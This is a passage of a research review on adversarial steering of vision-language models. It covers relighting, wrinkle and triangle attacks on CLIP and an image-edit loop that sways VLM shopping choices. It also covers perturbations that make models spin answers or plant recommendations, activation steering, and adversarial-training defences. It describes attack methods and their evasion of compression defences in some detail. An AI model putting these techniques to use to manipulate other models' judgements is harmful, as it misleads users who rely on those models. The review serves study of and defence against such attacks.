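For these edits to work, real encoders must respond to smooth patterns such as shading and backgrounds, presumably because these help to identify objects in ordinary photographs. The size of the edits isn't enough to explain their effect. In the linear example from earlier, brightening every value by 50 levels would typically move the score by only about 50, because the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, whereas a fitted perturbation of 4 levels moved it by 2,328. Unusual lighting also takes a picture outside the range of the training data, which is the explanation *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) emphasises.

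These edits sacrifice control as well as faithfulness. The lighting and wrinkle methods below only push a model away from the right answer, and nine numbers are probably too few to make a dog look like a chosen breed of cat. Testers also have to make sure that the right answer stays the same. *RoboStressBench* (2026), a set of robot scenes with altered lighting and materials, tells the image editor to preserve the layout and the objects. *RoboStressBench* describes such edits as changing the visual evidence by changing how the existing scene is seen.

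### Lights, shadows and wrinkles on the same photographs

Liu and colleagues' method, ITA, places three imaginary lamps in a scene, each with a position, brightness and radius. A diffusion model for relighting then redraws the whole picture. ITA searches for lamp arrangements, trying 20 per round for up to 200 rounds, with a loss that includes a small LPIPS penalty. Using 300 COCO photographs, ten from each of 30 categories, they tested whether CLIP models could pick the right label from 80. GPT-4o rated each picture's naturalness on a four-point scale.

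Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, used the same photographs to test wrinkles like those in cloth or paper. They add up large, medium and small folds to get a height for every point in the picture. Each fold is a wave around a randomly placed centre and dies away with distance. The method shifts pixels in proportion to the slope, which bends outlines and stretches textures, then adjusts the brightness:

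new value = warped value × (b + β · height)

Height runs from 0 to 1, b lies between 0.4 and 0.8, and β between 0.2 and 0.4. At the lowest point, a pixel value of 200 drops to between 80 and 160, though Hu and colleagues call this adjustment mild. They didn't test the warping and the shading separately, so some of the damage they attribute to wrinkles may come from darkening.

A genetic algorithm searches for the best wrinkles. It keeps a population of eight settings, combines and mutates the better ones, and stops after 350 evaluations per picture. The fitness function ranks the settings. Its measure of appearance is

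S = (1 − α₁) · SSIM + α₁ · (1 − LPIPS)

As long as the model still gives the right label, the fitness is

F = (1 − α₂) · A + α₂ · S

where A rises from 0 to 1 as the model's confidence in the right label falls. Once the label changes, the fitness becomes

F = 1 + η · S

An edit that fools the model always scores above 1, the maximum for one that doesn't. With α₂ = 0.3, a subtle wrinkle that doesn't quite fool the model (A = 0.8, S = 0.95) scores 0.845. If η is 0.5, an ugly wrinkle that does fool it (S = 0.2) scores 1.1. Once an edit succeeds, appearance matters only in comparing it with other successes, and the function sets no minimum for appearance. S also measures closeness to the source, although the study reports naturalness.

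These are the results on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest of the four CLIP models:

| Edit | Accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 3.65 |
| Natural Light Attack | 94% | 2.32 |
| Shadow Attack | 84% | 2.11 |
| ITA, random lamps | 71% | 2.56 |
| ITA, optimised lamps | 46% | 2.11 |
| Wrinkles, "random" | 52% | 2.71 |
| Wrinkles, "best" | 43% | 2.29 |

In ITA, "random" means relighting without optimisation, and Hu and colleagues appear to use the word the same way. Natural Light Attack and Shadow Attack are older methods that add a local patch of light or shade.

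Wrinkles lower accuracy more than both older methods and look at least as natural. They also outperform ITA at each stage. Random wrinkles lowered accuracy by 45 points and naturalness by 0.94, or about 48 points of accuracy per point of naturalness. Going from "random" to "best" wrinkles lowered accuracy by only 9 more points and naturalness by another 0.42, or about 21 points of accuracy per point of naturalness. Relighting shows the opposite pattern, with a ratio of 24 for random lamps and 56 for the optimisation that followed. So a search doesn't always get less efficient as it goes on, but in both cases stronger steering made the picture less natural.

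Calling these edits "natural" is generous. Even the most natural edit in the table lost almost a full point on a four-point scale, and a VLM, not a person, gave the scores. The reported effect of α₂ on the trade-off between success and appearance is also hard to trust. A larger α₂ gives more weight to appearance in the formula, yet Hu and colleagues report that raising it increased success and made the pictures look worse. Either the formula or the label on that experiment may be reversed.

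Zhao and colleagues went further, lowering OpenCLIP's accuracy to 29% with a coloured triangle, but they give no naturalness score. The triangle is half transparent and covers at most about 5% of the picture. The attack's success rate was low at opacities under 0.3 and rose sharply at 0.5. They also projected triangles onto real objects using a flashlight, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out. One model then described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". A viewer would surely see the triangle but might take it for a reflection.

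The edits also affected full VLMs. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68% of questions correctly on the clean photographs, 48% after relighting, 45% with wrinkles and 24% with the triangle. LLaVA uses the same type of CLIP encoder that the edits were fitted to, so this is a fairly easy kind of transfer.

Automatic naturalness scores can be even less reliable than GPT-4o's ratings. Yang and colleagues relit photographs with colours that ChatGPT suggested and a gradient search refined, then measured naturalness with NIQE, for which lower is better. In the attack on BLIP-2, the relit COCO pictures scored 8.35 and the untouched ones 9.52, which would mean that relighting made real photographs look more natural. In the attack on BLIP, relighting raised the score from 5.79 to 9.78. The untouched photographs' scores should not depend on which model is attacked, yet they differed widely between the two attacks.

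### A loop that rewrites the editing instruction

The most natural way to change a photograph may be to ask an image editor for a better one. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, studied whether this changes which product, house, hotel or job candidate a VLM chooses. They optimise the text of the editing instruction, and the image editor (Google's Nano Banana) turns it into pixels. Their main method, competitive visual prompt optimisation (CVPO), works as follows:

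1. The editor makes two improved versions of the source from a general instruction, such as to make a hotel more appealing to travellers.
2. Three judges, all of them Gemini 3 Flash with different prompts, choose between the versions. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and its vote counts only if it makes the same choice twice.
3. The judges explain what would have made them choose the loser. A language model uses this feedback to write several new instructions.
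4. The editor applies each instruction, working from the winner and the source. The best result replaces the loser.
5. The loop repeats until the votes split about evenly or it reaches 30 rounds. The average was 17.4.

An even split is a sensible place to stop because Cherep and colleagues assume that every picture has a hidden utility U for the model:

probability of choosing a over b = σ(U(a) − U(b))

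The logistic function σ is 0.5 when the two utilities are equal. If new instructions no longer win more than half the time, the loop has reached a picture that is hard to improve.

The loop also needs a rule that stops the editor from replacing the subject, since the easiest way to sell a worn suitcase is to show a new one instead. An edited picture x is allowed only if I(x, x₀) = 1, where I tests whether x shows the same thing as the source x₀. Light, framing, background and props may change. In practice no program checks this, and the editor only receives an instruction to keep the product, the person's identity or the structure of the building exactly unchanged.

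### How far choices moved

Cherep and colleagues used 100 pictures for each of the four tasks and showed them to nine VLMs in pairs. The two pictures in a pair always showed different items, for example an edited photograph of one backpack and the original photograph of another. Without any effect of editing, each version would win about half its comparisons. The results for CVPO, averaged over the four tasks, were:

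| Who chose | Original | First edit | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 28.0% | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| People | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

A single general instruction produced most of the effect, and the loop added about 15 points. The loop used only Gemini 3 Flash, yet the edits worked about as well on models from other companies. They transferred without the several surrogate encoders and careful cropping that pixel methods need, probably because they change things that all the models have learned to favor.

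People also favored the edited images. In the study with 64 participants and 1,920 choices, they chose the final version more often than the original by 37 percentage points, compared with 42 for the average model. The edits changed people's choices most for portraits of job candidates (from 18.6% to 72.1%) and least for products (from 38.0% to 60.4%). People's preference for the final CVPO version over the first edit could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

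One difference between the models and the people appeared when Cherep and colleagues compared the final pictures from CVPO and two other optimisation methods. Depending on the model, VLMs chose pictures from the weakest method, VTG, 13% to 31% of the time and pictures from CVPO 54% to 77% of the time. People chose them almost equally often, at 51% and 52%. The human study was too small to detect slight preferences, but a gap as large as the models' would very likely have shown up. Some of what CVPO adds therefore seems to appeal to VLMs but not to people.

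To find out what the loop had changed, Cherep and colleagues had a VLM describe the differences between each original and its final version, then grouped and summarised the descriptions. Some CVPO themes for each task were:

| Task | Changes to the setting | Changes to the thing itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Amber light, guests and staff in formal dress | Velvet armchairs, marble tables, living green walls |
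| Houses | Dusk instead of daylight, no power lines or parked cars | Pools, patios, outdoor kitchens, new siding |
| People | Office backgrounds, tighter framing | Business suits, glasses, smiles |
| Products | Furnished rooms, golden light, hands using the product | Opened to show contents, such as cash and cards in a wallet |

(The division into two columns is a rough one and does not come from *Visual Persuasion*.)

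When the researchers combined these themes into a single instruction and applied it to new pictures, the results beat the general instruction for hotels, houses and people. The combined instruction did worse for products, since advice that suits a backpack may not suit a bed. Separate instructions of this kind for each product category reached 59.2%, against 55.9% for the general instruction, but the difference could be due to chance.

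### Was it still the same house?

Cherep and colleagues tested the identity rule with people. For each task, participants had to match ten originals with their final CVPO versions. Two participants tried to match each of the 400 pairs, and both failed on only 11 (2.75%). Ten of these were portraits, and one was a frying pan that was nearly identical to another in the same collection. Individual participants were correct about 85% of the time, and those who took longer did better.

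The test shows that the edited pictures are recognisable, but not that they are accurate. A participant only has to tell one house from nine others, and a distinctive roofline is enough for that, even if the edit has added a pool and new siding. A buyer would consider the added pool an important change.

A stricter check would list the features that matter to the buyer and test whether each one survived. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026), a benchmark for image editors, partly does this by scoring identity, image quality and instruction-following separately. The instruction-following judge sees both pictures and can deduct points for unrequested changes. But it would not deduct points for a pool if the instruction included one, as CVPO's instructions sometimes did.

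### Is the model misled, or is it responding properly?

A model that misidentifies an object in the wrinkled or relit photographs is clearly wrong, because a banana under coloured light is still a banana. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide a similarly clear case in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They asked eight VLMs to score how well generated pictures matched an instruction, such as one for three flamingos in a meadow. Edits such as extra brightness, black borders and beauty filters inflated the scores, although none of them changes the number of flamingos.

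Choosing a product is harder because there is no single right answer and the picture is part of the evidence. For example, a shop might photograph a backpack again in better light, and the model might then prefer it to a rival product.

Arguably, the model is responding properly. Good light shows the stitching and true colour, which a buyer wants to see, and a careful photograph may also be evidence about the seller. People shifted their choices almost as much as the models did, so a model that ignored presentation would be a poor stand-in for the person it shops for.

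One can also argue that the model is misled, since the user receives the same backpack however the photo is lit. If better light can reverse the choice between two different backpacks, it can make the model pass over the one its user would have liked more.

Which argument wins depends on whether the edit carries information, and probability theory gives a way to check. After the model sees a well-lit photograph, the odds that the backpack is good should be

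odds before × (share of good backpacks with such a photograph ÷ share of poor backpacks with such a photograph)

Suppose that 60% of good backpacks and 30% of poor ones have professional photographs. Such a photograph should then double the odds that a backpack is good, so a model is right to prefer the well-lit one. Once a free editing tool gives 95% of both kinds the same lighting, the photograph should no longer change the odds. A model that learned from older photographs may still double them and be misled.

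A lamp lets the camera record stitching that was too dark to see, while an image editor has only the original photograph. The editor can bring out detail the file already contains, but beyond that it has to invent plausible stitching.

Many of the edits in *Visual Persuasion* change more than lighting. A house with a pool is worth more, so a model that prefers it is responding sensibly to false evidence, and the fault lies with whoever added the pool. Cherep and colleagues accept that the line between presentation and substance can be fuzzy, and that some added amenities could rationally raise the chance of being chosen. But they don't report how much choices change when an edit alters only light and background. The 42-point gap therefore combines the effects of invented features, better presentation and tastes that only the models have. Those tastes are the hardest to justify as a basis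 for choosing, since they don't even reflect what people like.

Two studies of AI shopping agents give clearer examples of deceptive and acceptable edits. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) added fabricated bestseller badges to the photograph of a pack of Diet Pepsi without changing the text or ratings. This is plainly deceptive because the badges misstate a fact. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had a second model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to an AI buyer, but instructed it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. A similar rule for pictures would allow the lamp but not the pool.

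If differences in presentation shouldn't affect a shopping agent's choice, the agent could try to remove them before choosing. Cherep and colleagues used an image editor to even out the irrelevant differences between two pictures. After three passes, people's preference for the optimised hotel pictures fell from 72% to 57%. The models' preferences also became more even, though their choices depended more often on which picture came first. But the editor works partly by adding features of the optimised picture to the original, so an accurate photograph could end up with invented features too.

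## Changing the framing while keeping the content

Steering can change the framing of a model's description, meaning its tone, style or point of view, while keeping the facts correct. Suppose a chart shows a share price that falls sharply at the end, and a user asks how this might affect investors. A model could answer that the drop will frighten them or that it lets them buy cheaply, and both answers fit the chart.

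Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made such a chart for LLaVA in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. LLaVA's answer for the original image was a warning that investors could lose confidence. A perturbation designed for a positive spin changed the answer to describe the drop as an opportunity to buy at a lower price, while one designed for a negative spin led to a description of fear and investors selling their shares. The answer for the original image was already negative, so the negative spin mostly added emphasis.

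### A picture that acts like a learned prompt

People normally set a model's tone with words, which the language model converts into vectors. A soft prompt is a set of vectors that an optimiser adjusts directly until the model behaves as intended, and these vectors need not correspond to any sentence. Outsiders can't feed vectors into somebody else's model, but they can supply a picture, whose visual tokens enter the same sequence as the words. An altered picture can therefore steer the model as a soft prompt would.

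Zhang and colleagues make one as follows:

1. ChatGPT receives the original picture and writes 100 questions about its subject.
2. ChatGPT answers every question with the chosen framing. If fewer than 80% of the answers follow it, according to an automatic check, ChatGPT starts again.
3. PGD adjusts the picture so that the target model becomes more likely to give these answers to 40 of the questions.
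4. The other 60 questions serve as the test.

In step 3, the optimiser solves

minimise the average over i of −log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, x + δ) over δ, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

where qᵢ is a question and yᵢ is ChatGPT's answer to it. Ordinary output-text steering uses the same loss with one fixed answer. Here the answers differ from question to question and describe the real picture, so a perturbation that hid the subject from the model would make most of them less likely. The loss rewards the framing and the content together.

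### Results on three older models

The tests tried twelve framings on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all from 2023, using 15 photographs and a budget of 32/255. Classifiers or ChatGPT judged whether each answer had the intended framing. The table covers seven of the twelve framings. Each cell gives the share of answers with the intended framing for the original picture, the original picture with a text instruction, and the altered picture without one.

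| Framing | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 / 61 / 44% | 13 / 68 / 41% | 11 / 36 / 43% |
| Negative | 16 / 16 / 33% | 3 / 25 / 5% | 26 / 2 / 18% |
| Informal | 1 / 60 / 18% | 2 / 2 / 36% | 7 / 99 / 21% |
| In Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80% | 0 / 1 / 21% | 0 / 1 / 37% |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45% | 0 / 27 / 18% | 0 / 13 / 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38% | 0 / 37 / 15% | 0 / 10 / 37% |
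| Promotes an investment scheme | 0 / 36 / 51% | 0 / 9 / 33% | 0 / 1 / 49% |

French gave results close to Spanish, and inserting a web address worked in 22% to 31% of answers. The remaining three framings (neutral, formal and English) are weak tests because the models mostly answered that way already.

The altered picture beat the text instruction in 14 of these 21 comparisons, but the text instruction was a weak baseline because the models were poor at following instructions. LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when told to. InstructBLIP answered formally 94% of the time without an instruction and 13% of the time when told to be formal. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions suppressed abilities the underlying language model still had, and that the perturbation restores them. An altered picture would have much less room to beat text instructions on a current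 model that follows them reliably.

Negative spin worked on only one of the three models. The share of negative answers rose from 16% to 33% on MiniGPT-4, but it rose by just 2 points on LLaVA and fell by 8 points on InstructBLIP. Positive spin raised the share of positive answers by 26 to 32 points on all three.

### Did the content survive?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the altered pictures kept their content by asking the target model whether the original label still described them. LLaVA answered yes for 96% of altered pictures and 100% of originals, MiniGPT-4 for 67% and 69%, and InstructBLIP for 83% and 93%. ChatGPT rated 95% to 98% of the models' answers as relevant to the pictured subject and to the question. For comparison, they tested a perturbation from other researchers that had the same budget but was trained on fixed text unrelated to the picture. With that perturbation,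 the models answered yes to the label question at most 30% of the time, and none of their answers was relevant. Whether the content survived therefore depended more on the training answers than on the size of the budget.

They report framing and relevance separately, but if 44% of MiniGPT-4's answers were positive and about 96% were relevant, at least about 40% were both.

Relevance is a lenient standard, though. One photograph shows a row of men with rifles. LLaVA first called them soldiers and added that it could not tell what they were fighting for. After one perturbation it called them a liberation army, and after another it called them terrorists, probably Taliban. Both answers are relevant to the picture, but they state facts that it doesn't contain, so the political framing has become a false description.

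The remaining check compared the pictures directly, and its results are much weaker than the paper suggests. SSIM between original and altered pictures averaged about 0.35. Zhang and colleagues find this acceptable because ordinary processing of the originals gave 0.38 to 0.39. But their processing included flips, rotations and changes of perspective, which lower SSIM by shifting pixels even when the picture looks clean. An altered picture stays aligned with its source, so a score of 0.35 reflects noise. At 32/255, PSNR can be as low as 18 dB. The alterations preserved the model's description of the content far better than they preserved the look of the photograph.

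### Smaller budgets

Zhang and colleagues tried smaller budgets on MiniGPT-4. They also tried limiting the overall size of the perturbation (its p-norm with p = 2) instead of the largest single change:

| Limit | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 18% | 16% |
| Largest change 16/255 | 26% | 27% |
| Largest change 32/255 | 44% | 33% |
| Overall size 6 | 25% | 20% |
| Overall size 12 | 40% | 20% |
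| Overall size 24 | 83% | 35% |

At 16/255, which is already a generous budget, positive spin gained only 8 points.

The last row is surprising. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture is 224 by 224 pixels, as MiniGPT-4 expects, an overall size of 24 corresponds to changing every value by about 16/255. The 32/255 budget allows twice that, yet it produced about half as many positive answers. The freedom to make large changes in a few places apparently helped more than a larger total change. Those places might be easy to spot, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test their pictures with viewers. By the same arithmetic, sizes of 12 and 6 correspond to a PSNR of about 30 and 36 dB, and most of the effect is gone at 36 dB.

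A narrower goal needs a smaller perturbation. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* limits the perturbation to 8/255 on newer models, including Qwen3-VL. It optimises the image so that the model gives an ordinary description when the user first asks about the picture and a planted recommendation when a chosen topic comes up later. During optimisation, the length of the conversation between the two varies, up to eight turns. The recommendation still appeared in tests with as many as 27 turns. Four people rated a sample of the replies on unrelated topics and found 95.2% of them helpful, though the sample came only from conversations in which the steering had worked. This is good evidence that a faint perturbation can add a fixed message to a model's answers while leaving its description of the image alone. However, a fixed message is simpler than a tone that has to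 fit every answer.

### Transfer and defences

Perturbations made on MiniGPT-4 also worked on four related or similar open models, where positive answers averaged 39% and negative ones 33%. They failed on GPT-4o, where positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%.

Even the results on open models look inflated, because Zhang and colleagues tried ten versions of each picture saved during the optimisation and kept the most successful. This may explain why InstructBLIP's answers had a negative tone 42% of the time for pictures made on MiniGPT-4, but only 18% of the time for pictures made on InstructBLIP itself.

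Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues cite several studies in which instructions hidden in images transferred unreliably between models, while perturbations that make a model misrecognise something transferred consistently. They attribute the difference to low-level visual features that many models share. A soft prompt has to suit a particular language model as well as an encoder, so a tone may be harder to transfer than an object.

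The effect is also fragile. JPEG compression lowered positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 23% and negative ones from 33% to 10%, roughly the rates for the original pictures. Diffusion purification had about the same effect. Zhang and colleagues say that added Gaussian noise does too, but this is inconsistent with the 66% positive answers they report after adding it. When they moved the change into a patch, steering survived JPEG compression, with 52% positive answers, but the patch is visible.

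One way to detect altered pictures is to flip, blur or compress a picture and measure how much its embedding changes. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity between a picture and its processed versions was 0.86 for originals and 0.61 for altered pictures. On LLaVA, the similarity ranges for the two groups overlapped, so the check would miss many altered pictures.

### Steering without changing a pixel

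Someone who runs the model can skip the picture and change the vectors inside it. The photograph then stays exactly as it was.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction, and many have labels such as "dog" or "sadness". Such dictionaries already exist for the text activations of several language models. Kravets and colleagues train the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model so that visual tokens fit the text dictionary too. They can then take the tokens that cover a dog and add a direction to each:

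steered token = token + α · direction

where α sets the strength. In one example, the model first says that a dog is happy because it is playing with a ball. After the researchers add the sadness direction, it says that the dog is not happy. Two further examples turn an awake dog into a sleeping one and a dog that is safe to approach into one that is not.

These are three selected pictures, each with a question that names the property. The sleeping dog isn't a change of framing, since the photograph shows the animal standing. Kravets and colleagues give success rates only for objects. In 100 test images, they removed an object from the description in 96 cases and replaced one in 87, but the model invented other details in 49 of the removals and 28 of the replacements.

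In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the emotion that a model reports for a picture by altering its activations. To get a direction for each of six emotions, they averaged the model's activations for faces or stories expressing that emotion and subtracted the average over all six. They then added a direction to the activations at every image position, scaled to half their typical size. On Qwen3-VL, this changed the reported emotion for 47% of face photographs but the reported gender for only 2%. Anger and fear also moved the model towards calling a scene dangerous, and happiness moved it towards calling it safe. Directions taken from written stories worked about as well as those taken from faces.

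### Fear and the threshold for danger

Steering a model with an emotion can change its decisions. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL to judge the safety of buildings from photographs taken after earthquakes. Without steering, the model flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms. Zhou then derived a fear direction from emotional scenes, excluding any with damaged buildings. When this direction was added during the assessment, the model flagged 75.7% of the unsafe buildings. When it was subtracted, the model flagged none. A random direction of the same size had no significant effect.

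To find out whether the model now saw damage better, Zhou used signal detection theory. H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model flags, F is the share of other buildings that it flags, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and c measures how much evidence it needs before it calls a building unsafe. Fear lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model called buildings unsafe on less evidence. d′ also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model was somewhat worse at telling which buildings were unsafe. The new values imply about 10 false alarms among the 28 other buildings.

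However, the content also changed. The model first wrote a report on the visible damage and then chose a rating. Adding fear only while it wrote the report produced 94.4% of the effect, so most of the change came from the model describing the damage differently. Framing and content are hard to separate in this kind of judgement.

All three methods need access to the running model, including its activations. The method of Kravets and colleagues also needs a trained dictionary and a specially trained connecting layer. A person who publishes a photograph has none of this. The experiments show that a model's reading of a picture can change while the picture stays the same, but they don't show that a small pixel change could produce the same shift. A direction could serve as a target for such a pixel change, as it did when de Senneville and colleagues made a dress look damaged to a model.

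### Does a framing cost less than a new object?

Changing the framing of a description is plausibly easier than changing its content. To make a model describe a dog as a cat, a perturbation has to remove the evidence for the dog and add evidence for the cat, whereas to make the description of the dog gloomy, it only has to add evidence.

The best support comes from de Senneville and colleagues, who found that an object's name was about half as easy to change as attributes such as colour and activity. At a strength that changed the chosen attribute in 40% of cases, their edits changed the object's name in only 4.7% and an unrelated attribute in 2.6%. But colour and activity are facts about the object, and tone may behave differently. Xing and colleagues' figures of 47% and 2% don't settle the question either, because they never tried to change the gender.

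Only some of the perturbations that produce a gloomy answer also leave the description correct, so keeping the content can require a larger perturbation budget but never a smaller one. In MiniGPT-4, the embeddings of the altered images had an average similarity of 0.58 to those of their originals, compared with 0.54 for two unrelated images. A perturbation that only added a tone would presumably have moved the embedding less.

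The perturbation budgets for changing framing and replacing content can't be compared fairly, because the models, optimisers and tests all differ. Taken at face value, they suggest that framing is harder to change. TokRA completely replaced the main object in 38.2% of images at 4/255, while positive spin on MiniGPT-4 needed 32/255 to reach 44%. But the soft prompt used for spin has to set the tone of answers to 60 new questions, far more than TokRA's test requires.

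None of these studies compares framing with object replacement at equal pixel budgets. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues come closest, with a contrast at 4/255 between product advice and naming a chosen person. However, they shifted the advice by making a watch resemble a toy, which changes the content. A direct test would use the same photographs, model and optimiser for both goals and raise the budget from 1/255. It would also have to subtract the share of answers that already have the chosen tone, which was 18% for positive spin on MiniGPT-4.

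## Adversarially trained models and human observers

Most of the steering described so far works because models respond to patterns that people barely see. That suggests an argument about models without this weakness. If only visible features can change a model's interpretation, anyone who steers it has to change the picture visibly, and no better method can get around the trade-off. The argument needs three premises:

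1. Training can make a model respond only to features that people can see.
2. Changes that people fail to notice do not shift people's own judgements. If they did, a model that sees as people do would have the same weakness.
3. Any change that people notice makes the picture less faithful or less natural.

A little notation makes the premise about training easier to test. Take any pattern p that someone could add to a picture, such as grain in the sky or stripes on fur. Let m(p) be the strength at which it changes the model's interpretation, and h(p) the strength at which people notice it. Invisible steering is possible if

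m(p) < h(p) for at least one pattern p

so training would have to raise m(p) to at least h(p) for every pattern.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation of each training image, then adjusts the model's weights θ so that even this perturbation does little harm:

minimise over θ the average over images x of [the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, θ)], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

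PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the outer part is ordinary training. The ε in this formula is the trained budget.

Adversarial training favours visible features because small perturbations can't easily remove them. Suppose cats differ from dogs by a contrast of 40 levels around the ears and by a faint regularity of 2 levels in the fur. A perturbation of at most 4 levels per pixel can erase the fur pattern and add its opposite, but it can reduce the contrast around the ears by only a fifth, by darkening the lighter side by 4 levels and lightening the darker side by 4. A model that relies on the fur pattern keeps failing during training, so training shifts its weights towards the contrast around the ears.

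Two methods, TeCoA and FARE, apply this to CLIP. Both fine-tune an existing vision encoder on ImageNet and leave the text encoder alone, but they use different losses. TeCoA's is

L = −log(exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ))

where sₖ is the similarity between the perturbed image's embedding and the embedding of "A photo of" followed by class k, and y is the correct class. The loss is low if the perturbed image still matches the right class name. FARE needs no labels:

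L = ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

Here f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one, which learns to give a perturbed image of a dog the same embedding that f₀ gives the unperturbed image.

*Robust CLIP*, which introduced FARE, identifies two problems with TeCoA. TeCoA's loss uses only ImageNet's class names, so the embeddings of everything else can shift. The loss also does not depend on the length of an embedding, which VLMs use. FARE keeps embeddings close to the original CLIP's, so the new encoder can replace the old one in a VLM without retraining the language model. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

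### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compared these methods and several successors on 16 image collections, using a small CLIP encoder. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then under attack, with the same budget for training and testing:

| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
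|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3 / 38.4% | 49.2 / 26.3% | 37.5 / 14.0% |
| FARE | 61.9 / 38.7% | 57.1 / 29.3% | 47.7 / 17.9% |
| TRAG | 63.7 / 44.4% | 59.6 / 35.1% | 54.6 / 22.2% |

Ordinary CLIP scored 65.6% on unaltered images and 0.35% under attack at 2/255.

TRAG, Cui and colleagues' own method, keeps the new embeddings near the old ones, as FARE does, but it penalises drift in the image embedding most along the directions in which the text encoder's output moves when its input changes slightly. TRAG loses far less ordinary accuracy than TeCoA, but it doesn't make the encoder respond to images as people do. At 4/255, the attack still overturned about three fifths of the answers that TRAG's encoder would otherwise have got right, so m(p) is evidently still below h(p) for many pictures, even inside the trained budget.

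The loss of accuracy on ordinary images is also uneven. At 2/255, TRAG's encoder lost less than 2 points on STL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, but 13 points on car makes and models, 16 on flowers and 21 on food dishes. People can see the details that separate two cars or two flowers, so training seems to have removed some visible features along with the invisible ones. Part of the loss may come from fine-tuning only on ImageNet.

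### Vision-language models with robust encoders

*Robust CLIP* also tested a harder attack, which had to produce a chosen text rather than just any wrong answer, as the attacks above did. The attack ran for 10,000 steps on each image to make LLaVA-1.5 return one of six fixed texts, such as advice to sell stocks. With the ordinary encoder, it succeeded in all 150 attempts at a perturbation budget of 2/255. With a FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at 4/255, it failed in all 150, even at 4/255. With encoders trained at 2/255, it failed in every attempt at 2/255 but succeeded in 2.0% (FARE) and 3.3% (TeCoA) of attempts at 4/255.

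This is good evidence for the premise about training, at least for very small changes and fixed sentences, but the answers became less accurate. Given an unaltered photograph of two horses in the snow, LLaVA mentioned only one horse with either robust encoder. After the attack, LLaVA with TeCoA's encoder called the animal a black dog.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, repeated the targeted test with 25 pictures and three captions, and raised the budget to 8/255. The FARE encoder only partly resisted the attack at 4/255, the budget it was trained at, and at 8/255 the attack largely succeeded again. The weaker resistance at 4/255 may be due to the larger pictures (336 pixels across instead of 224), which give the attack more pixel values to change.

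Another encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, held up at both budgets. It is the same size as LLaVA's usual encoder, but its makers used adversarial training throughout its pretraining on images and captions from the web, instead of adding it at the end. Malik and colleagues also measured how well LLaVA's captions matched captions written by people, using a score called CIDEr. These are averages over two collections of photographs, for attacks that only try to spoil the caption:

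| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

The stronger attack tries several reference captions and returns to the pictures that survived the first round.

Robust models lose much less performance on unaltered images when they are trained at large scale. A bigger version of the encoder, AdvXLCLIP-H, even scored slightly higher than ordinary CLIP on unaltered COCO photographs (122.7 against 121.3), though its size probably helped. The encoder itself also has to be robust. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with its ordinary encoder, the caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the stronger attack still reduced the score to zero.

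Malik and colleagues compared the visual features of altered pictures with those of the originals. For ordinary CLIP, the cosine similarity was 0.53, and it rose to 0.71 when they added random noise to the altered pictures. The steering evidently relied on delicate patterns that noise disrupts. For a LLaVA with a robust encoder and further adversarial training, similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise. The stronger attack at 8/255 still cut this model's caption score from 92.1 to 43.5.

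Adversarially trained models also still make mistakes at very small budgets. In an example from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attack changed no pixel value by more than two levels, yet LLaVA described a construction crane as a giraffe with both TeCoA's encoder and FARE's. The paper's own method, which adds full captions to the training, gave the right answer. A person can understand the error because a crane and a giraffe have similar outlines, but no person would make it after such a small change to the image.

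### Pictures recovered from an embedding

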